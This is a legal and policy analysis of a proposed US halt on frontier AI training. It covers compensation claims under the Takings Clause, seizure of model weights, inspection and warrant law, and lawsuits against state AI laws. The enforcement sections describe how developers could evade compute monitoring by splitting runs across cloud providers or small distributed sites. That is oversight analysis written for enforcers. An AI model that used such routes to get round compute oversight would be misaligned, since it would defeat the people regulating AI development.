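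Congress passed a ban on whiskey sales in November 1918, ten days after the fighting in the First World War ended. A Kentucky company with whiskey in storage demanded compensation. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co.* (1919), noting that the company had more than seven months to sell its stock before the ban took effect. Three weeks later, in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey*, a New York brewer lost by only one vote under a law that gave him no time to sell his weak beer. An AI halt that took effect immediately would more closely resemble the brewer's case.

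In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a federal ban on selling Native American artifacts that contained eagle feathers, even feathers collected legally before the ban. The Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge admission to see them. It called the loss of future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim. A laboratory that could keep a finished model but not release it would be in a similar position, except that it could not charge for access to the model, because that would be a release.

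The closest precedent for a national halt is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board, which managed the wartime economy, ordered nonessential gold mines to close. The mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The government wanted the miners to move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order exempted small mines, and the owners of the closed mines kept possession of them. It lasted almost 33 months, about as long as the Lake Tahoe moratorium.

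Six mining companies won in the court that then heard such claims, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and it had no need for the gold. The majority also thought that income lost to temporary restrictions was insignificant compared with the uncompensated sacrifices other people made in the war. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he saw no practical difference between closing a mine and occupying it for the same period.

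Few miners moved to mines producing the metals the government wanted. A congressional report described the order as "the only Government order closing a productive industry" and its effect on manpower as negligible. The mining companies argued that the order was so arbitrary that it amounted to a seizure. The Court found the order reasonable and noted in a footnote that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction rather than money. An AI company that mainly objected to the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary would likewise have to try to block the law rather than seek compensation.

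In another wartime case, the government had to pay because it had taken physical control of the property. In 1943 it seized a coal mine and operated it for a time to avert a national strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking, but the owner recovered only the part of its losses that came from the government's operation of the mine. By this logic, the government would owe more for running a laboratory's data center for a month than for barring the laboratory from training there for two years.

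AI companies would answer that the government closed the gold mines in wartime, and that gold keeps its value in the ground while chips and models quickly become outdated. The wartime argument has weakened since 1958. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel, which produces plutonium that other countries might use in weapons. Several companies had invested heavily in a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, with the government's encouragement. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit rejected their claim for compensation, reasoning that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. However, the companies had never obtained the operating license they needed, whereas no American law has required a license to train a model.

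### Chips and unfinished models

A halt would leave chips and data centers with their owners, who could still run existing models on them, rent them to scientists, or train systems below the threshold. Some chips would earn less because every laboratory would be seeking other uses for its training clusters at the same time. Courts would assess a partial loss like this under the *Penn Central* balancing test, and a company would have to lose far more than Mugler did to have a promising claim.

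The companies' best argument would concern what they expected when they invested. Training needed no license then, and the executive order of June 2026 barred the use of its terms to create a license requirement. The government could respond that prominent people had called for a moratorium since 2023, and that some of the companies' own executives had joined calls for regulation. A court might side with the companies on expectations and still rule against them on the other two factors.

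A laboratory that rents its chips could have an even weaker claim to compensation. During the First World War, a company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel at less than the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output, so Omnia never got its steel and sued for the value of the lost contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation because the government had not taken the contract, only made it impossible to perform. A laboratory that had to keep paying for a cluster it could no longer train on would be denied compensation for the same reason, although its contract with the cloud company might excuse it from paying.

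A company could more plausibly claim a total loss on an unfinished training run. It would keep the copies of the weights saved during training, but it could not finish or release the model during the pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra* the Court relied on the land recovering its value. A half-trained model may never regain its value, because two years later competitors abroad will have something better and the company will probably want to start again with newer methods.

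The government would reply that the company cannot divide its business into pieces and claim a total loss on one of them. *Penn Central* supports this, since the Court refused to treat the air above the station as separate property. The Takings Clause also doesn't cover much of the company's loss, because the electricity and chip time have already been used up and the profit it hoped to make from the finished model was never its property.

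### Trade secrets

Much of a laboratory's value lies in information, such as how it selects its training text or keeps a large training run from failing. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides. The Court held that the agency had to pay if it used or revealed trade secrets in data Monsanto submitted while the statute promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, after Congress had warned companies how the agency might use it.

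*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) argues that this rule is a growing threat to AI regulation. AI companies rely on secrecy more than most companies do because the law gives them little other protection. Copyright probably does not protect model weights, since a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. A secret loses all protection once it becomes public. Legislators who can't agree on what an AI system must do tend to make companies publish information about it instead. Musser expects these disclosure requirements to conflict with the Constitution as they become more detailed.

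The one precedent for striking down a whole law on this ground is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston invalidated a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publishing a secret destroys all its value, as in *Lucas*. The other thought the *Lucas* rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* balancing test. Musser notes that the Massachusetts law offered the companies no way to get compensation. A federal AI law would be less likely to be struck down, because companies could already sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims.

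Sokhansanj (2026) replies in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that a company has to show that it would be revealing a real trade secret, one that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that it reasonably expected to keep the secret. That was difficult for Elon Musk's company xAI, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already published what the California law required. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any secrets.

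Trade-secret claims pose even less of a threat to a halt. An order to stop training doesn't make a company publish anything, and to enforce a compute threshold the government mainly needs to know how much compute a company used. The Ban Act's inspectors would see much more, but showing a secret to an official does not make it public, and a separate statute makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets. Musser advises drafters not to promise secrecy that the government might later want to break. That would protect the government from having to pay, although companies would probably share less with inspectors.

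### Weights surrendered for destruction

The Ban Act's most expensive provision for the government could be the one that makes a company surrender its technology to be destroyed. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court distinguished taking property from regulating it. A rule that takes a farmer's raisins automatically requires payment, while a limit on how many he may sell does not, even if it costs him just as much. A department that took a company's only copies of a model would plainly be taking possession of them, not just regulating their use.

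Law professor Ilya Somin made a related argument in June about another Sanders proposal, which would transfer half the stock of large AI companies to the government. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he argued that confiscation is still a taking even if its sponsor calls it a tax. He cited *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which a landlord won even though cable television equipment took up only a little space on her roof.

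The government would answer that it was seizing contraband, and it doesn't have to pay for property that an owner forfeits by breaking the law. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let the state keep a car in which a man had met a prostitute. His wife owned half of the car and didn't know what he had done, but she received no compensation. A company that trained a model after Congress had banned such training would have no better claim than she did. If it lost a valuable model over a few hours of illegal fine-tuning, it might still object under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids forfeitures grossly out of proportion to the offense.

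A model that was legal when its developer trained it is a different case. Reason points out that the bill would forbid anyone to possess a system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If today's models already have that trait, as the sponsors claim, some laboratories would own contraband on the day of enactment, despite having broken no law until then.

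Owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly, were in nearly this situation. In 2018 the government classified the devices as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit denied compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) because Congress had banned new machine guns for private owners decades earlier and had let a federal agency interpret the ban. The Supreme Court later held that the agency had interpreted it wrongly. No such ban existed when today's AI models were trained, so that reasoning would not help the government avoid compensating their owners.

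The government would have to argue that the model was a nuisance. *Lucas* offers some support for this. The majority said that the owner of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault could expect no payment if the government ordered the plant removed. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple trees, and the Court required no payment for the cedars. A model that had already broken into other companies' systems would resemble the cedars. A good score on a test of research skills would be a much weaker reason to call a model a nuisance, particularly since *Lucas* does not let a legislature avoid payment just by declaring a use harmful.

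In an emergency the government could rely on *United States v. Caltex* (1952) to avoid paying. In December 1941 the Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* recounts that the government later paid for the fuel and vehicles the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court agreed that the government owed nothing more. Officials could cite this case if they wiped a model while it was attacking a power grid, but probably not if they kept the weights in a vault for six months before wiping them.

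Congress could avoid much of this dispute by ordering companies to keep dangerous weights offline in their own storage, which would restrict their use without the government taking possession. But thieves might copy the weights, or the company might secretly run them, so sponsors who fear superintelligence may prefer to have the weights destroyed even if the government has to pay.

OpenAI would have a better claim for money than Meta because its weights are secret, though Meta would be the stronger plaintiff in a free-speech case. Meta has no secret to lose in weights it has published, and a surrendered copy would have little market value when anyone can download another.

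### A hypothetical claim

Suppose a company owns a data center with 100,000 chips, worth $6 billion. It uses 60,000 of them to run a popular chatbot and 40,000 to train a successor. It also has a finished model that it uses only for its own research. Congress enacts a halt on day 60 of the successor's 90-day training run. The department then decides that the research model can automate AI research and orders the company to hand over every copy.

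At $2 an hour per chip, the company has spent about $115 million on computing for the run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run has used about 8.3 × 10^25 operations and passed the threshold on its eighth day. The company could still legally use a copy saved on day seven, though it would not be worth much.

| What the company claims | Amount | What it would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| The data center's value falls to $4.2 billion | $1.8 billion | Nothing. It has lost 30 percent, and Mugler lost 75 |
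| Computing for the unfinished run | $115 million | Nothing, or at most this sum if a judge treated the run as separate property |
| Profit it expected from the successor | $4 billion | Nothing. Expected profit is not property |
| Training methods that lose their lead over foreign rivals | $300 million | Nothing. Nobody has revealed them |
| The research model | $2 billion | $2 billion if the model was legal and harmless; nothing if it was forfeited or a nuisance |

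The company asks for about $8.2 billion but has a realistic claim to only $2 billion, all of it for the research model. Interest at 4 percent a year would raise that to about $2.4 billion after five years of litigation.

The two sides would disagree about the $2 billion. Compensation is normally the price a willing buyer would pay, which is hard to establish because companies seldom sell the weights of their best models. The government would also argue that a model nobody may legally possess has no market value. Judges usually ignore a fall in value caused by the taking itself, but they might be less willing to do so if a general ban had come first.

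### From one company to an industry

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. If a halt cut the value of everything they bought by 30 percent, as in the example, they would lose about $218 billion. The government would have to repay almost none of that. The companies would keep the buildings, chips and power equipment and go on using them for cloud customers, advertising and existing chatbots. They could also cancel planned purchases. The remaining loss would mostly be a fall in the market price of computing, which investors normally bear when a law changes.

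The government's main financial risk would come from surrendered models, and would depend on how many legal ones the department decided to destroy. If the government seized 30 models worth $2 billion each and lost every case, it would owe $60 billion before interest. Few models are likely to be worth that much, since newer releases have overtaken many older ones.

Congress could decide to pay even where the Constitution does not require it. The gold miners repeatedly asked for this, but bills to compensate them failed in the 1940s, and the law they obtained in 1952 merely let them sue even though the normal deadline had passed. A promise of payment for legal models might be more useful to the government than it would have been in 1942, because a laboratory that expected nothing for its weights could easily keep a copy, whereas a mine owner could not hide a mine. Musser suggests having arbitrators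 set the price of trade secrets first, with court as a last resort, as Congress did for pesticide data.

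## Inspections, detection and enforcement

The machines that produce model weights are much harder to hide than the weights themselves, which fit on a few hard drives. The training run described earlier, in which 10,000 chips take 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, would draw about 14 megawatts if each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts. That is roughly the average demand of 11,000 American homes. To enforce a halt, the government would have to find such machines, learn what they were computing, and prove in court who had used them for a prohibited run.

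In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technological readiness of 35 measures that could help with a halt. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant work, and "low" that no working prototype exists. The table gives their grades for the measures most useful in detecting a training run, and an obvious gap in each.

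| Measure | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Chips that buyers resell or smuggle |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | Chips already sold without the feature |
| Periodic inspections of data centers | High | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Monitoring at the data center, including outside measurements of its workload | High | Training that resembles ordinary use |
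| Monitoring software on the machines | Low | Anything an operator can make the software overlook |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High | Small teams whose members all want to continue |

### Finding a training run

Regulators would naturally start with chip sales, because Nvidia and a few other companies design most advanced AI chips. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, and the seller will have a record of the buyer but may not know where the chips went afterward. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month.

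Inspectors would next need a list of sites. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published data in 2025 on about 500 AI supercomputers, some of them only planned, and estimated that the data covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's working capacity. About three-quarters of the computing power they found was in the United States. The largest sites are easy to see, and Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite photographs, partly by counting the cooling units outside.

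The government could use satellite photographs without a warrant. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), environmental officials photographed a 2,000-acre chemical plant from an airplane after Dow refused them a second visit. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that this was not a search. It suggested that using satellite equipment unavailable to the public might require a warrant, but anyone can now buy satellite photographs.

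Smaller sites pose a greater problem for enforcement. In March 2026 Sanders introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards. Its draft defines such a center partly by an electrical load above 20 megawatts, along with features such as dense racks or liquid cooling. A site just under that load could pass 10^25 operations in about 20 days, and a 2-megawatt site could do so in about 200 days. An agency that monitored only the largest sites would therefore miss many that could break the law.

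Electricity use also gives some idea of what the chips are doing. During conventional training, thousands of chips work in step at nearly full power for weeks, while the power used to run a chatbot rises and falls with user demand. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is harder to tell apart from serving customers because much of it consists of the model writing huge numbers of answers, which a program then scores.

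A company that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), customers generally can't object when the government obtains a bank's records about them, and the same reasoning would probably cover bills for computing. Congress could also require cloud companies to report large jobs, as banks report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer could avoid a simple reporting threshold by splitting a run across providers, for example by renting 2,000 chips from each of five. To detect this, the law would have to require providers to identify their customers, and someone would have to combine the reports.

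Employees can reveal what outside measurements can't, such as whether five rented clusters are working on one model. Some might be willing to do so. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly supported the Ban Act. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, restrains only the government, so prosecutors could use documents an employee handed over unprompted. The amendment could apply if officials had asked the employee to copy them.

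### Smaller sites and better algorithms

A developer could also divide a training run among many buildings. Chips normally exchange results at every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for about a hundred steps before the sites combine their changes over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens this way, using chips on three continents.

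That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, so one at the Ban Act's threshold would be about 170 times larger. The arithmetic does not rule out a distributed run of that size. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would use about 0.7 megawatts apiece, too little to stand out in a photograph. Splitting the work would lose some efficiency, and the developer would still have to obtain 10,000 chips, so tracking chips is more promising than looking for large buildings.

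Better algorithms make the threshold less effective. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, in 27 months a developer would need only 1,000 chips for work that takes 10,000 today. The secretary could respond by lowering the threshold to 10^24, but inspectors would then have to watch far more sites.

Barnett and colleagues warn that unmonitored chips would become dangerous if such progress continued. They list countermeasures, including banning some lines of research, tracking where important researchers are and whom they work for, and monitoring their computers. They grade the technology for tracking researchers "high", but the law is a serious obstacle. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records. A judge could not issue a warrant merely because someone knew how to train an AI model.

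### When inspectors need a warrant

Businesses also have Fourth Amendment rights. In 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical company in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the work areas. Nobody had complained about the company, and Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for Barlow, 5 to 3, even though Congress had authorized such inspections.

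The ruling did not make inspections difficult. An inspector can get an administrative warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral plan. For example, if an AI regulator planned to inspect every data center with more than 5,000 advanced chips twice a year, a judge would have little reason to refuse the warrants.

The Court allows some warrantless inspections of businesses in closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a warrantless police search that had found stolen property at a Brooklyn junkyard, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory plan, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion well enough to substitute for a warrant. New York's law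 limited inspections to business hours and to vehicles, parts and certain records.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. Five justices struck down the requirement because owners could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority said the Court had recognized only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, partly because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

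The government would argue that advanced AI does pose such a risk. Its most useful precedent is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld surprise inspections of mines. The Court reasoned that such inspections could not require a long history of regulation, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power would then never qualify for them. Mark and Scher also use nuclear licensing as a model for AI, noting that reactors need separate permits for construction and operation.

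AI companies would reply that almost nobody inspected them before the Ban Act, and that if heavy regulation under a new statute were enough to justify inspections without a warrant, Congress could abolish the warrant rule for any business. After *Patel*, that argument would have a fair chance of succeeding. Much would depend on whether judges accepted the evidence of danger, which experts disagree about.

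Requiring chips to report their own location could lead to a similar dispute. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down a rule that required charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry trackers that reported their position every hour. The court ruled mainly on other grounds but said the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment too. The location of a chip fixed in a rack reveals much less about anyone's movements than the location of a boat, so companies challenging a chip rule would have a weaker Fourth Amendment case than the boat operators had.

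### Access to systems, staff and facilities

Scripps News describes the Ban Act as giving regulators "full access" to companies' systems, staff and facilities. A law that granted such access without further limits would probably be too broad to satisfy *Burger*. Congress could instead let inspectors routinely visit only the data centers and offices where covered work takes place, and examine only chip inventories, power readings and training logs. Inspectors checking an operation count don't need to read customers' chatbot conversations on the same machines.

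Inspectors may also have trouble questioning staff, because each employee has a Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, although the company does not. Some violators would face up to 20 years in prison, so many executives would have good reason to say nothing. The government could compel an employee to talk only by granting immunity, which would bar it from using the employee's answers, or evidence derived from them, to prosecute that employee. It would probably do better to give immunity to junior engineers and prosecute the person who approved the training run.

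Accepting a federal charter would not by itself mean that a company had consented to warrantless inspections. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a New Mexico pawnbroker with a federal license to sell guns objected when an agent inspected his locked storeroom without a warrant. He lost because someone who chooses that business and accepts the license knows that inspections come with it. But in *Barlow's* the Court confined this idea of implied consent to closely regulated industries. A charter would strengthen the argument that AI had become one, but the government would still have to make that argument. A company that could not lawfully operate without a charter would have little choice about accepting it, and the company could not waive its employees' rights in their homes and phones.

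The charter would also come too late to support inspections during the halt. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin immediately and that companies would need charters only after it ended. No company would have accepted a charter's conditions while training was forbidden, so inspectors would need actual consent, a warrant, or a court willing to treat AI as closely regulated from the first day.

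### The chemical weapons model

Congress dealt with this problem in 1998, when it passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, including American ones. Under the law, the government must first ask the owner, who can refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, officials need only an administrative warrant for a routine visit to a declared plant. For a challenge inspection, which another country can request at almost any site it suspects, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A judge normally hears either warrant request without the owner present, so the owner cannot use the hearing to delay the visit. Willfully obstructing an authorized inspection is illegal.

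An AI law could use nearly the same system. Companies would declare every site above a certain number of chips, and inspectors would visit those sites with administrative warrants. Undeclared sites would be more difficult. Violations are more likely there, and the government would need evidence before it could inspect them. A tip from an engineer might be enough if shipment records and electricity use supported it.

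The chemical law keeps inspectors away from research and personnel data unless the treaty requires access, since they can test for a banned chemical without reading a company's research. That rule would not work for AI inspections, because an inspector would have to see some research records to know which computations belonged to which model.

The government would be wise to get warrants even if the Ban Act did not require them. Getting a warrant might delay a search by a day. If the government searched without one and a court then decided that AI was not closely regulated, the whole inspection program would be in legal jeopardy. Prosecutors might keep the evidence from the first searches, because *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) generally lets them use what officers found while reasonably relying on a statute that a court later struck down, but they could not count on that for searches made after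 the ruling.

### Staff and prosecutors

The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed, so the government would most need inspectors while the department was still hiring them. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it, but those agencies already had staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a more worrying comparison, because the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, three years after Congress created the bureau.

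The AI department would also compete for engineers with companies that pay some of them millions of dollars a year, while ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. Congress could raise the cap, or the department could borrow experts from the national laboratories. The FBI could investigate suspected violations in the meantime, although few of its agents could tell from a training log how many operations a run had used.

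Prosecutors would then have to prove recklessness, which they would not need to do under a law like the federal food and drug act. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held the president of a supermarket chain responsible for rats in a Baltimore warehouse because he had the authority to correct the problem. His fine was $250, and the Ban Act's penalties are far heavier. Under the Act's recklessness standard, an executive who approved a budget for 10,000 chips over 29 days would have trouble claiming ignorance of the total number of operations. But if several teams had each trained part of a model and nobody had recorded the combined total, a jury might doubt that any one person knew it. Congress could help prosecutors by requiring each company to appoint an officer to certify its operation counts, which would also make a false certificate a crime.

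### Training abroad

A company might avoid the ban by training its model in another country. Courts presume that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and Tom's Guide describes the ban as covering development "in the United States". Congress could extend the ban to American citizens abroad, whom it has long had the power to regulate. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a license, and some companies quickly took American employees off such work.

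Those rules would not stop a foreign company with foreign staff. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists export controls among the tools for preventing superintelligence elsewhere. Withholding new chips would slow foreign developers, but it would not affect the chips they already have. If Pilz and colleagues' sample is representative, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States. That capacity could not quickly absorb the whole American industry, but it is more than enough for a few training runs just above 10^25.

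Barnett and colleagues also consider a worldwide moratorium on producing AI chips. Rival governments could verify it more easily than a limit on training, because they would only have to check that the few dozen advanced chip factories had stopped production. But American officials cannot enter a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's permission.

Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a pause with China's president, Xi Jinping, and compared the effort to the arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, Scripps News reported. Those talks led to inspections at a private company, Hercules, where Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, from 1988 to 2001. An AI company losing its main business would be less willing to cooperate than Hercules, which was a defense contractor and had strong reasons to work with the Pentagon.

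### How long a halt would hold

People who think a halt is enforceable can point to how few companies work at the frontier and how much equipment they need. A training run of 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold, would take 100,000 chips more than nine months and draw about 140 megawatts. Nobody could hide a run that size from utilities, chip suppliers and thousands of employees. The largest companies also have the most to lose from breaking the law, and their leaders have said they would accept a slowdown. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

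This argument is convincing for the largest training runs but much weaker for runs near 10^25, which would need only a few thousand resold chips in an ordinary warehouse. A halt with a higher threshold would therefore be easier to enforce but would allow more dangerous models, and improving algorithms would make that trade-off worse each year. Most of the halt plans that Barnett and colleagues examined rely on technology that is not ready, particularly controls built into the chips.

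Enforcement would also depend on the president, who appoints the prosecutors and the department's secretary and could decline to enforce the law, as Trump did with the TikTok law. Congress could try to get around a reluctant president by letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Whistleblowers already sue companies that defraud federal programs this way, and the Supreme Court has held that they have standing. Such suits would give an engineer who knew of a secret training run a financial reason to report it and a way to take it to court.

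A hostile administration could still stop a whistleblower's lawsuit. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government may step into a whistleblower's fraud case and have it dismissed, and that judges should nearly always agree if the government gives a reasonable explanation. Three justices also questioned whether Congress can let private citizens sue on the government's behalf.

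## Lawsuits against state AI laws, and whether a state could halt training

States have passed AI laws while Congress has mostly debated them, so much of the case law so far concerns state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, brought three of the four notable lawsuits in 2026, and a political committee in Montana brought the other. None of the challenged laws restricts training, but companies would reuse many of the same arguments against a halt. One of the cases could also weaken the reporting rules that any halt would need.

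### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company claimed that the law took its trade secrets without payment, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow.

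Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. In the excerpts of his order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he treated the summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them to compare products. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence the output of the company's models, but Bernal found no sign of that in the statute. The remark about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

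Bernal then had to decide how strictly to review AB 2013. The Supreme Court reviews some compelled disclosures leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) if they are purely factual and uncontroversial. He thought AB 2013 might qualify, but noted that the Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under that test, but found that it had not shown it probably would.

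The vagueness claim fared worse. Bernal thought the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, and he noted that xAI had called the word "dataset" unclear but used it without difficulty throughout its complaint. The takings claim also failed. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

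xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. The three judges seemed skeptical of xAI's arguments and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

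### Why the appeal matters for a halt

To enforce a compute threshold, the government would need companies to report on their chips and computing, and a company could challenge each required report as compelled speech. The test the Ninth Circuit chose would affect how easily the government could defend against that challenge.

xAI wants the judges to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that keep advertising from deceiving customers, or at most to speech that proposes a sale, as Sokhansanj explains. A confidential report on a company's chip inventory does neither. If the court accepted xAI's argument and applied strict scrutiny to everything else, the government would have to prove that it needed each item and had no less burdensome way to get it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act among the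 laws at risk. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less, because those claims depend more on the wording of AB 2013.

California and its supporters want a test close to rational-basis review. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which argues for a relaxed standard that would cover accurate information about commercial products. Even under Bernal's intermediate test, companies could still sue over each new reporting rule, and a preliminary injunction could keep inspectors from getting information for months.

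Sending the reports to officials instead of publishing them might not avoid the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the state on request. The court objected that the law made companies express opinions about controversial content. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with Musk's social media company against a law that made platforms report how they defined hate speech and disinformation.

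An operation count, though, is a fact rather than an opinion, and the government could compare reporting it to reporting income on a tax return. A required written assessment of whether a model might cause a catastrophe is much closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2024. Congress could protect a halt by requiring operation counts, chip inventories and power readings in one section of the law and risk assessments in another. A court could then strike down the second section and leave the first in force.

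A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts only in nine western states and two Pacific territories, but those states include California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so the ruling would also apply to a federal reporting rule. The panel could avoid the larger question by holding that xAI's evidence was too weak for an injunction under any test. According to Transformer, the experts following the case think a sweeping win for xAI is unlikely.

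### Colorado withdraws its law

xAI made the argument most relevant to a halt in Colorado, where it claimed that developing an AI model is itself expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. No judge ever decided whether that was right.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination against consumers. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9, arguing that the act would force it to change its models' outputs to fit the state's views. The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists xAI's claims as free speech, equal protection, due process and the burden on interstate commerce.

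The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It argued that the act compelled speech, made companies take account of race and sex, and imposed an undue burden, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, would not enforce the act for the time being, and xAI would not seek a preliminary injunction until the state had finished any new law and the rules to carry it out.

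On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a law that mostly requires transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that some or all of xAI's original claims may now be moot.

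The lawsuit only partly explains the end of the act. LexBlog notes that Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the original in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once. But xAI got the state to stop enforcing the act 18 days after suing, without having to prove anything. A state halt on training would likewise depend on an attorney general who wanted to defend it.

### Minnesota and the cost of waiting

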